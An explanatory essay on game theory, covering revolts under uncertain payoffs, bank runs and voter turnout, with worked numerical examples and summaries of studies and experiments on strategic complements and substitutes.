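*Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study of people who flag social media content, suggests a different kind of reasoning. The interviewees described acting on their own values, and two said they relied on their own sense of right and wrong. Some had flagged posts after other people urged them to, but most of them stressed that the final decision was theirs. One said she did so only if she agreed with the others' reasons. Someone who flags a post because she thinks it is wrong to leave it up has no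 obvious reason to hold back when others are already flagging it, and the threshold would not change her decision.

However, interviews of this kind can miss free-riding, because they cover people who flag posts and not those who scroll past because they assume others will report them. People may also give moral reasons for choices that depended partly on how useful they expected a report to be. A website could have both users who report for moral reasons and users who care about being pivotal. A change in the threshold or in the similarity of users' information would then affect only the second group, and the average response would be smaller than in the laboratory.

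## A revolt whose value is uncertain

If a project needs everyone, nobody can free-ride, and in the threshold model each person's willingness to join only encouraged the rest. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011), in *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs*, show that this willingness can fail to encourage others when people don't know whether the project is worth completing. In their model, two citizens, whom we can call Clara and David, each decide whether to revolt. The revolt succeeds only if both take part, and the regime punishes anyone who revolts alone. Success gives both the same payoff, which may be better or worse than the status quo, and each has a private signal of that payoff.

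Such doubts are common in real revolutions. In *When Can Citizen Communication Hinder Successful Revolution?*, Shadmehr and Bernhardt point to the Arab Spring, which led to a more democratic government in Tunisia and a military dictatorship in Egypt. In a 2013 survey, fewer than 13 per cent of Egyptians considered the Arab Spring a victory.

If Clara and David knew the payoff, they would face a pure coordination problem. With payoffs measured relative to the status quo, Clara gains v from revolting if David also revolts and loses d, the penalty for revolting alone, if he doesn't. If v is positive, each wants to do what the other does, so both revolting and neither revolting are equilibria. If v is negative, neither revolts.

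### News in another person's decision

With private signals, David's decision also tells Clara something about the payoff. Let r be the chance that he revolts, and let v now be the payoff she expects from success given that he does. Her gain from revolting is

r × v − (1 − r) × d

If David becomes readier to revolt, r rises. But v falls, because he now revolts on worse signals too.

Suppose David's signal is equally likely to be high, middle or low. Given each signal and what Clara already knows, the expected payoffs are 3, 1 and −2, respectively. The penalty is 1.

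| David revolts on | High only | High or middle | Any signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that he revolts | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Expected payoff if he does | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Clara's gain from revolting | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Clara prefers a David who revolts on high or middle signals to one who holds back on middle signals or to one who always revolts. Suppose he starts revolting on one more signal, which arrives with probability p and implies a payoff of x. If Clara revolts, only her result at that signal changes, from −d to x, so her gain from revolting changes by p(x + d). David's additional revolt discourages her exactly when x is below −d, that is, when succeeding with him at that signal is worth less to her than failing alone.

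A fall in the average payoff is not enough to discourage Clara. When David starts revolting on middle signals, the average falls from 3 to 2, but her gain rises by 2/3, because on those signals she gets a payoff of 1 instead of a penalty of 1. Only his revolting on low signals, where the payoff is −2, discourages her. If the penalty were 3, even that would encourage her. Her gain would rise from −1 to 1/3 when he added middle signals, and then to 2/3 when he added low ones.

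If the low signal instead implied a payoff of −5, with the penalty back at 1, her gains would be 1/3, 1 and −1/3. She would join a selective David but stay home if he always revolted. Here too, single crossing holds in every state but fails on average.

With these last figures, Clara's expected payoff from a revolution is −1/3 before she considers what David will do, so she would rather keep the regime. But if he revolts only on high or middle signals, she should revolt too, because he will stop the revolution if his signal is low. Shadmehr (2011), in *Incomplete information games of conflict and collective action*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, calls revolting the "pivotalizing action". The outcome depends on what David knows only if Clara revolts.

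The effect on Clara also depends on why David has become more likely to revolt. Suppose that, with the original payoffs, he at first revolts 50 per cent of the time at every signal, and then 60 per cent. The expected payoff if he revolts stays at 2/3, and Clara's gain rises from −1/6 to 0. Learning that David is more likely to revolt could therefore encourage or discourage her, depending on whether he has become bolder in general or only less deterred by bad news.

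### Leaders and followers

The news effect is easiest to see when one person moves first. *Vanguards in Revolution* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2014) studies a vanguard, activists with the skills to start a revolt, and a follower who sees what the vanguard does before deciding. Once the vanguard has revolted, the follower no longer risks revolting alone and only has to judge whether success is worthwhile. In the table above, a follower in Clara's position would expect a payoff of 3, 2 or 2/3, depending on how readily the vanguard revolts. The follower is therefore always less willing to join when the vanguard revolts more readily.

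When the follower is more willing to join, the vanguard is less likely to fail alone but is also less protected against a success that turns out badly. Shadmehr and Bernhardt give the example of the Jacobins, who helped lead the French Revolution and were then destroyed by it. The two players' actions are therefore strategic substitutes for the follower, but a mix of complements and substitutes for the vanguard.

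A radical vanguard, which gains more from success than its followers do, starts more revolts but attracts less support for each. Shadmehr and Bernhardt find that a regime may be safer facing an extremely radical vanguard than a moderate one, and safer leaving the leaders of failed revolts unpunished than punishing them moderately.

They also find that a vanguard has reason to limit its use of force. A guerrilla group could terrorise villagers into supporting every attack, but it would then lose the benefit of what the villagers know. A vanguard that can choose any punishment does best to punish non-supporters just enough to make the villagers' payoffs match its own. Villagers then choose as the vanguard would if it had their information.

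### Accuracy, shared news and punishment

The 2011 article reports several results that contradict common beliefs about protest. A numerical version of the model shows how they can arise. Suppose the payoff from a successful revolution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each signal equals the true payoff plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The status quo now has its own value on this scale, so the payoff is no longer measured relative to it. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody revolts, so the figures below describe the equilibrium with the most revolt.

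Less accurate information can make revolt more likely. If the status quo is worth −1 and the citizens share their signals, they revolt together whenever they expect a revolution to be worth more than −1. This happens 89 per cent of the time, and would happen 96 per cent of the time if the errors in their signals were twice as large. The citizens start out thinking that a revolution would probably be an improvement, and noisy signals rarely change their minds. Under a good regime, worth 1, the same loss of accuracy lowers the chance of revolt from 11 to 4 per cent.

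Public signals can reduce revolt. Suppose the status quo is worth 0. If both citizens see the same public signal, they revolt when it is above 0. If they have private signals and there is no penalty, each revolts on any signal above about −0.54, because each relies on the other to stay at home if the other's news is bad. A public signal removes that protection because both citizens have the same news. A penalty makes relying on the other riskier, and once it exceeds about 0.33 in this example, citizens with private signals become more cautious than those with a public one.

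In the article on communication, citizens can pool their private signals. Talking helps them coordinate, but it also lets them share bad news about the revolution. Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove that talking makes the revolution less likely to succeed when the regime is bad enough, provided that it doesn't make the signals much noisier. The difference can be small. With a status quo of −1 and no penalty, the revolution succeeds about 90 per cent of the time if the citizens can't talk and 89 per cent if they can. Talking also lowers the chance of success in a version with a very large population.

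In the two-group model, press freedom helped people learn more about what others knew but no more about the regime. Here, talking also gives each citizen better information about whether to revolt. Shadmehr and Bernhardt mention that Syria unblocked YouTube and Facebook in 2011, during the Tunisian and Egyptian revolutions. The timing fits their argument but does not show that the government acted for this reason.

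The results on punishment are perhaps the most surprising. The next table returns to private signals and a status quo worth −1.

| Penalty for revolting alone | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution succeeds | 87% | 81% | 64% | 0% |
| One citizen revolts alone and suffers the penalty | 11% | 15% | 25% | 0% |

When the penalty is mild, both citizens usually revolt, so the regime falls and punishes nobody. As the penalty rises, each citizen becomes more selective about when to revolt, so it is more common for one to revolt alone and be punished. Above a penalty of about 1.43, nobody revolts.

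As the penalty rises from 0.5 to 1.4, the chance that at least one citizen revolts falls from 98 to 89 per cent, while punishment becomes more frequent. But if the status quo is worth 0, protest and punishment both become rarer as the penalty rises from about 0.33 to 0.49. Differences in the severity of punishment could therefore produce a positive correlation between protest and repression across countries, so such a correlation is weak evidence that repression provokes protest. Shadmehr's thesis makes the related point that the correlation can be positive or negative.

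### When good news keeps people at home

All these calculations assume cutoff strategies. If David uses one, Clara's best response is also a cutoff strategy, because a better signal makes her expect both a higher payoff and a better chance that he will join her. In Morris and Shin's model with strong substitutes, the best response to a cutoff strategy need not be a cutoff strategy.

If the penalty is too high, no cutoff works and nobody revolts, as in the last column of the table. Even when a cutoff equilibrium exists, there may be others in which people revolt only on moderately bad news. Shadmehr and Bernhardt's *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation* gives an example with the same distribution of signals, a status quo worth −5 and a penalty of 1. In one equilibrium, each citizen revolts exactly when the signal lies between −9.98 and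 −1.88.

Clara and David each revolt only when their own signal is between −9.98 and −1.88. If Clara's signal is 0, she expects a revolution to be worth 5 more than the status quo, but she stays at home because David has only about a 6 per cent chance of revolting. If her signal is −1.88, that chance is about 22 per cent, and success alongside him would be worth about 3.5 more than the status quo. This just balances the risk of failing alone, so she is indifferent. If her signal is −9.98, he is almost certain to revolt, but she is again indifferent because success would be barely better than the status quo.

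Each citizen stays at home on good news because the other does. The revolution therefore succeeds only about 3 per cent of the time, although both citizens would usually be much better off with it. The same game also has a cutoff equilibrium in which they revolt on every signal above about −10 and almost always succeed. Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove that whenever an equilibrium of the interval kind exists, citizens in the cutoff equilibrium with the most revolt act on every signal in the interval and on others outside it.

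These equilibria arise from fear of acting alone, which is the complementary part of the game, so they are not a sign of substitutes. Shadmehr and Bernhardt note that the same equilibria can occur when payoffs are private and Clara learns nothing about her own payoff from David's decision. The news effect does remove the general guarantee that the highest and lowest equilibria use cutoffs, so Shadmehr and Bernhardt had to prove the comparison with the largest cutoff equilibrium separately.

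Interval equilibria also require that no signal be good enough to make a citizen act alone. In an investment game where a good enough signal makes acting alone worthwhile, players with the highest signals all invest. But Shadmehr and Bernhardt construct an equilibrium in such a game where players invest on signals between −5 and 0, hold back between 0 and 5, and invest above 5.

### Reversible revolutions and private tastes

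David's readiness to revolt can discourage Clara only if success might be worse for her than failing alone. Suppose the citizens could undo a bad revolution with a total loss of 0.5, including the harm done in the meantime. In the original example, the low signal would then imply a payoff of −0.5 instead of −2. Clara's gain from revolting would rise from 1/3 to 1 and then to 7/6 as David became readier to revolt, so their actions would be complements throughout. If the total loss were 1.5, more than the penalty of 1 for failing alone, her gain would still fall slightly, from 1 to 5/6, when David went from sometimes revolting to always revolting.

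The basic model of Basak and colleagues in effect allows reversal without loss, so bad news about the regime's replacement plays no part in their discouragement environments.

In reality, a counter-revolution might be as likely to undo a good revolution as a bad one. If it restored the old regime half the time, regardless of the new regime's quality, the three payoffs would shrink to 1.5, 0.5 and −1. David's low signal would then neither encourage nor discourage Clara, but she would no longer join him if he revolted only on high signals. And if citizens have to organise a second revolt to undo the first, they face the same coordination problem again.

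The argument also changes if payoffs depend on private taste. Suppose Clara knows that success is worth 2/3 to her, whatever David thinks of it. Her gain is −4/9 if he revolts on high signals only, 1/9 if he revolts on high or middle signals, and 2/3 if he always revolts. More generally, a greater chance that he revolts can lower her gain only if she values success at less than −d, and in that case she would never revolt.

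In the two-person version with private tastes, Shadmehr and Bernhardt show that communication always makes a successful revolution more likely. They reach the same conclusion for a large population that agrees on the value of revolution but is unsure how strong the regime is. Their result about bad regimes therefore requires people to be unsure whether success is desirable, and not just to share some unknown. With more than two people, a little communication can prevent a revolt even when tastes are private. *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (Barbera and Jackson, 2016) shows that if each person knows how willing a few others are to revolt, there may be no equilibrium in which anyone revolts, even though a revolt could occur if people knew very little about one another or a great deal.

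Most revolts probably involve both private tastes and shared uncertainty. David's good news about a future government may concern jobs in his own industry, which matter less to Clara. If his signals moved her estimate only half as far from its average of 2/3, the three payoffs would be about 1.8, 0.8 and −0.7. Even the payoff after his low signal would then be better than failing alone, so every increase in his readiness to revolt would encourage her.

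## Bank runs

Depositors who run on a bank act on private news and on guesses about one another. In this game, participating means withdrawing one's money. Each withdrawal leaves less for those who wait, which gives them more reason to withdraw too. Economists therefore often use bank runs to illustrate strategic complements, but the label is accurate only until the bank's money runs out.

### The deposit contract

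*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) provides the standard model. Everyone deposits 1, which the bank invests. The investment returns 1 if the bank liquidates it early and a larger amount, R, if held to the end. After depositing, some people find they need their money early, and nobody else can tell who they are. The bank therefore promises a fixed payment r, slightly more than 1, to anyone who withdraws early. It pays people in the order they queue until it has nothing left, and at the end it divides whatever remains among those who waited.

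Promising early withdrawers more than 1 per unit deposited insures people against needing their money early, but it also makes a run possible. If only those in need withdraw, everyone else does better by waiting. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank has promised more than its investments will fetch, and anyone who waits gets nothing. Paying exactly 1 would rule out runs, but depositors would do no better than by investing the money themselves.

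Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, add the risk that the investment fails. It returns R with probability p and otherwise nothing. If a share n of depositors try to withdraw early, the payoffs are:

| | n below 1/r | n at or above 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw early | r | r with probability 1/(nr), otherwise 0 |
| Wait | R(1 − nr)/(1 − n) with probability p, otherwise 0 | 0 |

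Suppose r is 1.25, R is 4, the investment is sure to succeed and 20 per cent of depositors need their money early. The bank is empty once 80 per cent have withdrawn, and if everyone tries to withdraw, each has a 0.8 chance of getting the money. A patient depositor, meaning one who can afford to wait, faces these average payoffs:

| Share withdrawing | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
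| Withdrawing pays | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Waiting pays | 3.75 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from withdrawing | −2.50 | −2.08 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The gain from withdrawing peaks when 80 per cent of depositors withdraw. Beyond that point, waiting already pays nothing, and further withdrawals only reduce each person's chance of being paid before the money runs out. Withdrawals are therefore strategic complements up to 80 per cent and strategic substitutes above it.

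The gain from joining the eleven-person project also rose and then fell, but it became negative again once enough others had joined. Here the gain from withdrawing stays positive as it falls, so a depositor who is sure that a run is under way withdraws however large the run is. Goldstein and Pauzner call this pattern "one-sided strategic complementarities", meaning that the gain from withdrawing rises with the number of withdrawals wherever waiting is better. This condition is stronger than single crossing, which allows the gain to fall while it is negative.

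Diamond and Dybvig show that a bank can prevent runs by suspending withdrawals at the right moment, provided it knows how many people need their money early. In the example, it would stop paying after 20 per cent of depositors had withdrawn. Anyone who waited or was turned away would then get 3.75, however many others tried to withdraw. As more people join the queue, a patient depositor's gain from trying to withdraw rises from −2.5 to −0.5, because they are less likely to receive the smaller early payment. Withdrawals are still complements, even though no patient depositor wants to withdraw.

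Suspending withdrawals later does not have the same effect. In a version of the model in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), the bank suspends withdrawals only when its cash runs out, and then enters receivership. Depositors who have not been served share what is left with those who never tried to withdraw. Suppose the cash covers 40 per cent of deposits and receivership pays everyone left 70 pence in the pound. Once more than 40 per cent of depositors run, trying to withdraw gains a depositor 30 pence per pound if she is served and nothing otherwise. Her average gain falls from 30 pence to 12 as the run grows from 40 per cent of depositors to all of them, so the complementarity is again only one-sided.

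### Where the usual proof breaks

When everyone knows p, the model often has one equilibrium with a run and one without, and it doesn't determine which will occur. Goldstein and Pauzner therefore give each depositor a slightly noisy private signal of the bank's health. They also assume that patient depositors would withdraw from a sufficiently unhealthy bank even if no other patient depositor did, and would leave their money in a sufficiently healthy one even if everyone else withdrew.

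Under complements, these two extremes are enough to determine behaviour in between. Morris and Shin (2000) give the standard argument in *Global Games*. It starts with signals so good that a depositor waits even if everyone else withdraws. Depositors with slightly worse signals can count on those depositors to wait, so they wait too, and so on down. The same process works upwards from the worst signals, and the two meet at a single cutoff.

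Each step assumes that if a depositor would wait when as many people as possible withdraw, she would also wait if fewer did. With a queue, this can be false. Suppose that a patient depositor in the example thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of a run, and that otherwise only the 20 per cent in need will withdraw. If the run would involve 80 per cent of depositors, her expected gain from withdrawing is 0.7 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.125, so she withdraws. If it would involve everyone, the expected gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2.5, or −0.05, so she waits, because the longer queue reduces her gain from withdrawing in a run. As with the stallholder, the gain satisfies single crossing when the number of withdrawals is known, but the expected gain does not when that number is uncertain.

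Goldstein and Pauzner's proof has two parts. The first considers only cutoff strategies, in which patient depositors withdraw when their signals are below some value. Like the citizen at the cutoff in Shadmehr's model, a depositor whose signal equals the cutoff cannot tell how it ranks among the others, so she considers every share of withdrawals from 20 to 100 per cent equally likely. If we raise the cutoff and her signal together, this belief stays the same but the bank is healthier. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive, so only one cutoff can leave her indifferent.

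The argument also requires that depositors with signals below the cutoff prefer to withdraw. Suppose the cutoff is a 60 per cent chance that the investment succeeds, and each signal is off by at most one percentage point, with every error equally likely. A depositor at the cutoff thinks the true chance is between 59 and 61 per cent. One whose signal is 59.5 thinks it is between 58.5 and 60.5. She rules out chances between 60.5 and 61, where few people withdraw and waiting is better, and now considers chances between 58.5 and 59, where everyone withdraws and waiting is worse. Because the gain from waiting changes sign only once as the true chance rises, this swap can only make her more eager to withdraw.

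The second part rules out equilibria without a single cutoff, and needs the stronger, one-sided condition. Suppose depositors withdrew over some range of signals but waited again at worse ones. They would then be indifferent at both ends of the range. Goldstein and Pauzner match the bank's possible conditions around one end with those around the other, and show that at the lower end the bank is weaker and at least as many people withdraw. Both differences make waiting less attractive where it is the better choice, and neither can make it the better choice where it is the worse one. Waiting is therefore worth less at the lower end, so depositors cannot be indifferent at both.

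This argument relies on every error being equally likely. Morris and Shin point out that when complementarity fails at the cutoff, some patterns of error leave no cutoff equilibrium. With such a pattern, a depositor who gets a slightly worse signal might mainly infer that a run would include everyone instead of 80 per cent, and she might then wait. The first part of the proof extends to errors for which a better signal always makes better states relatively more likely. Morris and Shin did not know whether the second part extended beyond equally likely errors.

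### What the unique equilibrium predicts

When the noise is very small, we can calculate the cutoff by averaging the gain over all shares from 20 to 100 per cent. If depositors care only about average payoffs, patient depositors in the example run when the investment's chance of success is below about 60 per cent. Below a third, they would withdraw even if all the other patient depositors waited. Between a third and 60 per cent, they withdraw only because they expect others to. Goldstein and Pauzner call these runs "panic-based", even though the bank's health determines when they happen.

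The cutoff depends on how generous the contract is. With an early payment of 1.1, it falls to about 39 per cent. With a payment of 1, it is 25 per cent, and depositors run only when liquidating the investment is worth more than continuing it. Goldstein and Pauzner show that if depositors are sufficiently risk-averse and early liquidation is rarely efficient, a bank should still promise more than 1, but less than it would if runs were impossible.

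Goldstein and Pauzner suggest applying their method to other cases, including new share issues. A company may need a minimum number of investors to be viable. Once it has them, each further investor raises the price. The analogy works only if the price stays low enough for investing to remain worthwhile. Otherwise, the gain from investing crosses zero a second time, as in the eleven-person project.

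### When the label is right but the forecast is wrong

Treating withdrawals as complements throughout would cause little error in the example. If the gain stayed at 1.25 after the bank was empty, the cutoff would be about 62 per cent instead of 60. Basak and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem in *Similarity of Information in Games*, where withdrawals are complements over the whole range but an apparently obvious prediction about information is wrong.

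Two depositors each decide whether to stay or run. Running pays 0. Staying pays θ if the other stays and θ − 1 if the other runs, where θ is the bank's health and can be 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5. Whatever the bank's health, the gain from running instead of staying is 1 higher if the other depositor runs.

Each of the two depositors gets a good, middle or bad signal. The signals are accurate enough that a depositor with a good signal always stays and one with a bad signal always runs. In the largest possible run, a depositor with a middle signal runs too, but only if they think the other depositor is likely enough to have a middle or bad signal.

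More correlated signals can make this run harder to sustain, as with the two protest groups' reports about the regime. Suppose that θ is 0.5 half the time and takes each of the other two values a quarter of the time. The signals reveal the bank's health when it is good or bad. When θ is 0.5, each depositor is equally likely to get any of the three signals. A depositor who gets the middle signal therefore knows that θ is 0.5, so she runs if the other depositor is at least 50% likely to run.

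| Beliefs after a middle signal | Other's is bad | Other's is middle | Other's is good | Chance that the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signals | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| More correlated signals | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| More similar signals | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The last column assumes that the other depositor runs on a middle or bad signal. In the second row, when θ is 0.5, a depositor gets a bad signal only if the other does too, which raises the correlation from 0 to about 0.67. But a bad signal then never occurs with a middle one, so a depositor with a middle signal is more likely to face someone with a good signal. She expects the other to stay, so she stays too. The largest run now includes only depositors with bad signals, and when θ is 0.5, each depositor's chance of running in it falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

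The signals in the third row are more similar in the sense used for the two protest groups, which means that whatever signal a depositor gets, she thinks it more likely that the other depositor got the same one. The correlation between the signals is only 0.25, but the largest run is easier to sustain than with independent signals.

Basak and colleagues prove that greater similarity of this kind enlarges the set of symmetric equilibria in which no player randomises, in coordination games where each extra participant raises the gain from participating by the same amount. They also prove the converse, that a change in information which never removes such an equilibrium from any of these games must make information more similar in this sense. When players are unsure about a shared fact, such as a bank's health, a weaker form of similarity is enough to enlarge the set of cutoff equilibria.

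When depositors have more similar information, they are surer of one another, whether they are supposed to run or to stay. This enlarges the set of equilibria, which can then include both larger and smaller runs. Basak and colleagues conclude that a regulator should want depositors' information to be less similar if it expects the worst equilibrium and more similar if it expects the best. The regulator cannot determine which to expect just from knowing that withdrawals are complements.

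In congestion games, where actions are strategic substitutes, the same change shrinks the set of symmetric equilibria. Suppose two food vans each receive a tip about a festival half the time. A van with a tip earns 40 if it goes alone and loses 20 if the other goes too, and a van without a tip always loses money by going. If the tips are independent, a van with a tip expects to earn 10 when both follow their tips, so both do. If a van with a tip thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the other has one too, it expects to lose 5 when both follow their tips, so this is no longer an equilibrium. Both vans always staying at home is not an equilibrium either, because a van with a tip would gain by going alone. The only equilibria without randomising have one van following its tips and the other always staying at home.

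### Communities of depositors

The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which many people attribute to depositors reading the same messages on Twitter, partly motivated Basak and colleagues. Sverchkov and Wang (2025), in *Deposit Clustering*, observe that the bank's technology depositors relied heavily on their venture capitalists for financial news. Their model divides depositors into equal-sized communities whose members receive nearly identical signals, with small individual errors. The model has only one equilibrium, so it predicts whether clustered information makes runs more or less likely. Fewer, larger communities raise the cutoff below which depositors run.

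Clustering changes how the depositor at the cutoff thinks the bank's health and the number of withdrawals are related, but not what she believes about each separately. With independent signals, she expects few withdrawals when the bank is healthy and many when it isn't. When members of a community share the same error in their signals, she expects the number of them who run to depend less on the bank's true health.

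Suppose a depositor thinks the bank's investments are equally likely to return 1 or 3 per unit, and that withdrawals are equally likely to leave the bank with a quarter or three-quarters of those investments. Withdrawing pays her 1.1. If the higher return always comes with fewer withdrawals, staying pays 1.25 on average, so she stays. If returns and withdrawals are unrelated, staying pays 1 on average, so she withdraws.

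The prediction assumes that each withdrawal does more damage when the bank is healthier, which the label "complements" does not imply. Sverchkov and Wang justify this assumption by noting that a healthier bank would have earned more on the money it had to pay out. If depositors who stayed lost the same amount in a run whatever the bank's health, as in the two-depositor example, clustering would leave the cutoff unchanged.

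## Elections: whether to turn out

An extra vote helps one side and hurts the other, whereas a bank withdrawal weakens the bank for all its depositors. How one person's vote affects another's decision to vote therefore depends on which side each supports. In *A strategic calculus of voting*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983) modelled turnout as a game between two teams. Each person knows the size of both teams and either votes for their own side or stays at home. The side with more votes wins, and a coin toss decides ties. Everyone on the winning side receives the same prize, including those who stayed at home, and voting is the same burden for everyone.

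### When a vote matters

A person's vote produces a tie if their side would otherwise trail by one vote, and a win if the sides would otherwise tie. In both cases it raises their side's chance of winning by a half, so it is worth half the prize. In every other case it is worth nothing. The table gives this value as a share of the prize, before subtracting the cost of voting.

| Teammates who vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
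|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opponents vote | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three opponents vote | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If two people vote for the other side, a person's vote becomes worth casting when one teammate votes, remains so when a second does, and becomes useless when a third does. The incentive to vote rises and then falls, as in the threshold project, and here the opponents' turnout sets the threshold. When more teammates vote, a person has more reason to vote if their side is behind and less if it is ahead.

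Opponents' turnout has the opposite effect, as the two rows show. If one teammate votes, a third opponent's vote puts the team two votes behind, and this person's vote becomes worthless. If three teammates vote, a third opponent's vote turns a one-vote lead into a tie, and this person's vote becomes worth half the prize.

Voters usually have only a rough idea of the margin. If margins near the expected one are the most likely, people on both sides have more reason to vote when they expect a closer race. Suppose the Reds expect to beat the Blues comfortably. Higher expected turnout among the Blues narrows the expected margin, which gives both the other Blues and the Reds more reason to vote. Higher expected turnout among the Reds widens it, so both sides have less reason to vote. Turning out is therefore a strategic complement among the Blues and a strategic substitute among the Reds.

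Each voter responds in opposite ways to the two sides, so neither label fits the game or any single voter in it. Using the labels only for small changes near an equilibrium doesn't help, because all four effects are present at the same point. Reversing the order of one side's actions doesn't help either. The effects between the sides would still have opposite signs, like those between the criminal and the police, and the Reds would still be substitutes for one another. If the Blues became the favourites, all four signs would change.

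### Chickens' dilemmas

If each side has one voter and the cost of voting is less than half the prize, each does best to vote whatever the other does. Both then bear that cost, but the election is still a tie settled by a coin toss, as it would be if neither voted, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If one side has two voters and the other has none, one vote is enough to win and each voter would rather the other cast it, so the game is chicken. Larger elections combine the two games, and Palfrey and Rosenthal call them "chickens' dilemmas".

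Suppose the cost of voting is below half the prize. If the teams are equal, everyone voting is an equilibrium, because any one abstention would turn a tie into a defeat. If they are unequal and neither is empty, no equilibrium exists without randomising, because someone would always gain by switching. When one side leads by two or more, anyone who voted would rather have stayed at home. When the sides tie, someone on the larger team is at home and could win the election by voting. When one side leads by one, anyone at home on the losing side could force a tie by voting. If nobody on that side is at home, all its members voted and lost, and each would rather have abstained.

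The game has many equilibria in which people randomise. With three voters on each side and a cost just under a quarter of the prize, Palfrey and Rosenthal found eleven equilibria, including the one in which everyone votes. In large electorates, turnout in the equilibria they found is close to either zero or twice the minority's share of the electorate. If 40 per cent of people support the smaller side, turnout in the high-turnout equilibria is about 80 per cent, because nearly all of the minority and about the same number of the majority vote.

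Turnout can even rise with the cost of voting. Suppose all three members of one side vote for certain and the three on the other side randomise. If the cost rises from 25 to 32 per cent of the prize, the equilibrium probability that each member of the second side votes rises from 0.71 to 0.8. Because their side is trailing, a costlier vote is worth casting only if the other two members are more likely to vote. This equilibrium, like the lower one in the eleven-person project, is unstable if the other side keeps voting.

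### Private costs and large electorates

The high-turnout equilibria depend on people being able to predict the vote very closely. *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1985) models voters who are unsure of one another's preferences and costs. In its model, only people whose net cost of voting is negligible or negative vote in a large electorate. A person's net cost is negative if their enjoyment of voting or sense of duty outweighs the trouble.

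With private costs, people vote when their cost is below a cutoff. The cutoff equals half the prize times the chance that their side would tie or trail by one without their vote. Suppose 10,000 people split evenly between two sides, and each votes independently with probability one half. The margin then has a standard deviation of 50 votes, and a vote is worth about 0.8 per cent of the prize. If the split is 5,200 to 4,800 and people vote at the same rate, a vote is worth about three millionths of the prize.

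*On participation games with complete information* (2007) proves that, for almost all voting costs, the equilibria of the complete-information game survive when voters are slightly uncertain about each other's costs. In an electorate of a given size, small enough uncertainty therefore leaves the high-turnout equilibria in place. This is compatible with the result that they disappear as the electorate grows, because that result holds the uncertainty fixed.

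The model with private costs predicts that turnout rates are lower in larger electorates, higher in closer contests, and higher among supporters of the less popular side (the underdog effect). A vote is useful if the other votes are tied or if the voter's side trails by one. The minority is more likely to trail by one, so its supporters are more likely to be pivotal.

### Turnout in the laboratory

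Laboratory electorates are small enough for a single vote to affect the result. Schram and Sonnemans (1996), in *Voter turnout as a participation game*, tested the theory under winner-takes-all and proportional representation. According to Wikisum's *A selective survey of experiments in political science*, a set of student notes, the theory predicted that everyone would vote with probability 0.1 or 0.9 under winner-takes-all, and with probability 0.1 under proportional representation. Actual turnout was less extreme under both rules.

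Under winner-takes-all, both predictions can arise in an election with six voters on each side. If everyone votes with probability 0.1, a person has a 68 per cent chance of being pivotal. The chance falls to 45 per cent at a probability of 0.5, where the margin is hardest to predict, and returns to 68 per cent at 0.9. If voting costs 34 per cent of the prize, people are therefore indifferent between voting and abstaining at both 0.1 and 0.9. An equal rise in the probability of voting on both sides discourages a person from voting when that probability is below one half and encourages it when the probability is above one half.

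Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, ran elections with 3, 9, 27 and 51 voters, some nearly even and some lopsided. They found all three predicted effects, though the underdog effect was small. With nine voters, 44 per cent of the minority and 40 per cent of the majority voted in the lopsided election, compared with 48 and 45 per cent in the nearly even one. Turnout was below the equilibrium level in small electorates and above it in large ones.

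*The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game* (Kuo and Wang, 2013) repeated the nine-voter version and again found that closeness and underdog status raised turnout. Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014) also found broad experimental support for both effects. Their experiment broadly supported their theory's prediction that winner-takes-all produces higher turnout than proportional power-sharing when the parties are about equal, and lower turnout when there is a clear underdog.

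Duffy and Tavits (2008), in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, asked subjects how likely they thought they were to be pivotal. Two groups of ten played 20 rounds, and the instructions described voting as buying a "token". A token cost 18 cents, and each member of the winning group received $1. A coin toss before each round determined which group would win a tie, so a pivotal token was worth the full dollar. Subjects should therefore have bought a token whenever they thought their chance of being pivotal was above 18 per cent.

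Duffy and Tavits's subjects put their chance of being decisive at 33 per cent on average, while the true frequency was about 15. The gap narrowed with experience. People with higher estimates were more likely to buy a token, but only 52 per cent of those above the 18 per cent threshold bought one, compared with 40 per cent of those below it. Subjects had little reason to correct their overestimates, because on average they earned slightly more than they would have by following the threshold rule exactly. Khanna and Xia's subjects also overestimated their importance when reporting harmful posts.

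Subjects were also less likely to buy a token if many members of their own group had bought one in the previous round. This fits free-riding, and the two-team game predicts it when a team is level or ahead.

### Polls and expected winners

Not every experiment has found the underdog effect. Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, ran 440 elections among 198 subjects in groups of nine. Each subject preferred red or blue and received $2 if that colour won. On average, two-thirds preferred the colour of a hidden jar. In some groups, everyone learned the jar's colour before deciding whether to vote, as if from a perfect poll. The table compares turnout in these groups with the equilibrium prediction.

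| Turnout after a perfect poll | Expected minority | Expected majority |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 25 cents: predicted | 100% | 70% |
| Cost of 25 cents: observed | 38% | 63% |
| Cost of 50 cents: predicted | 39% | 19% |
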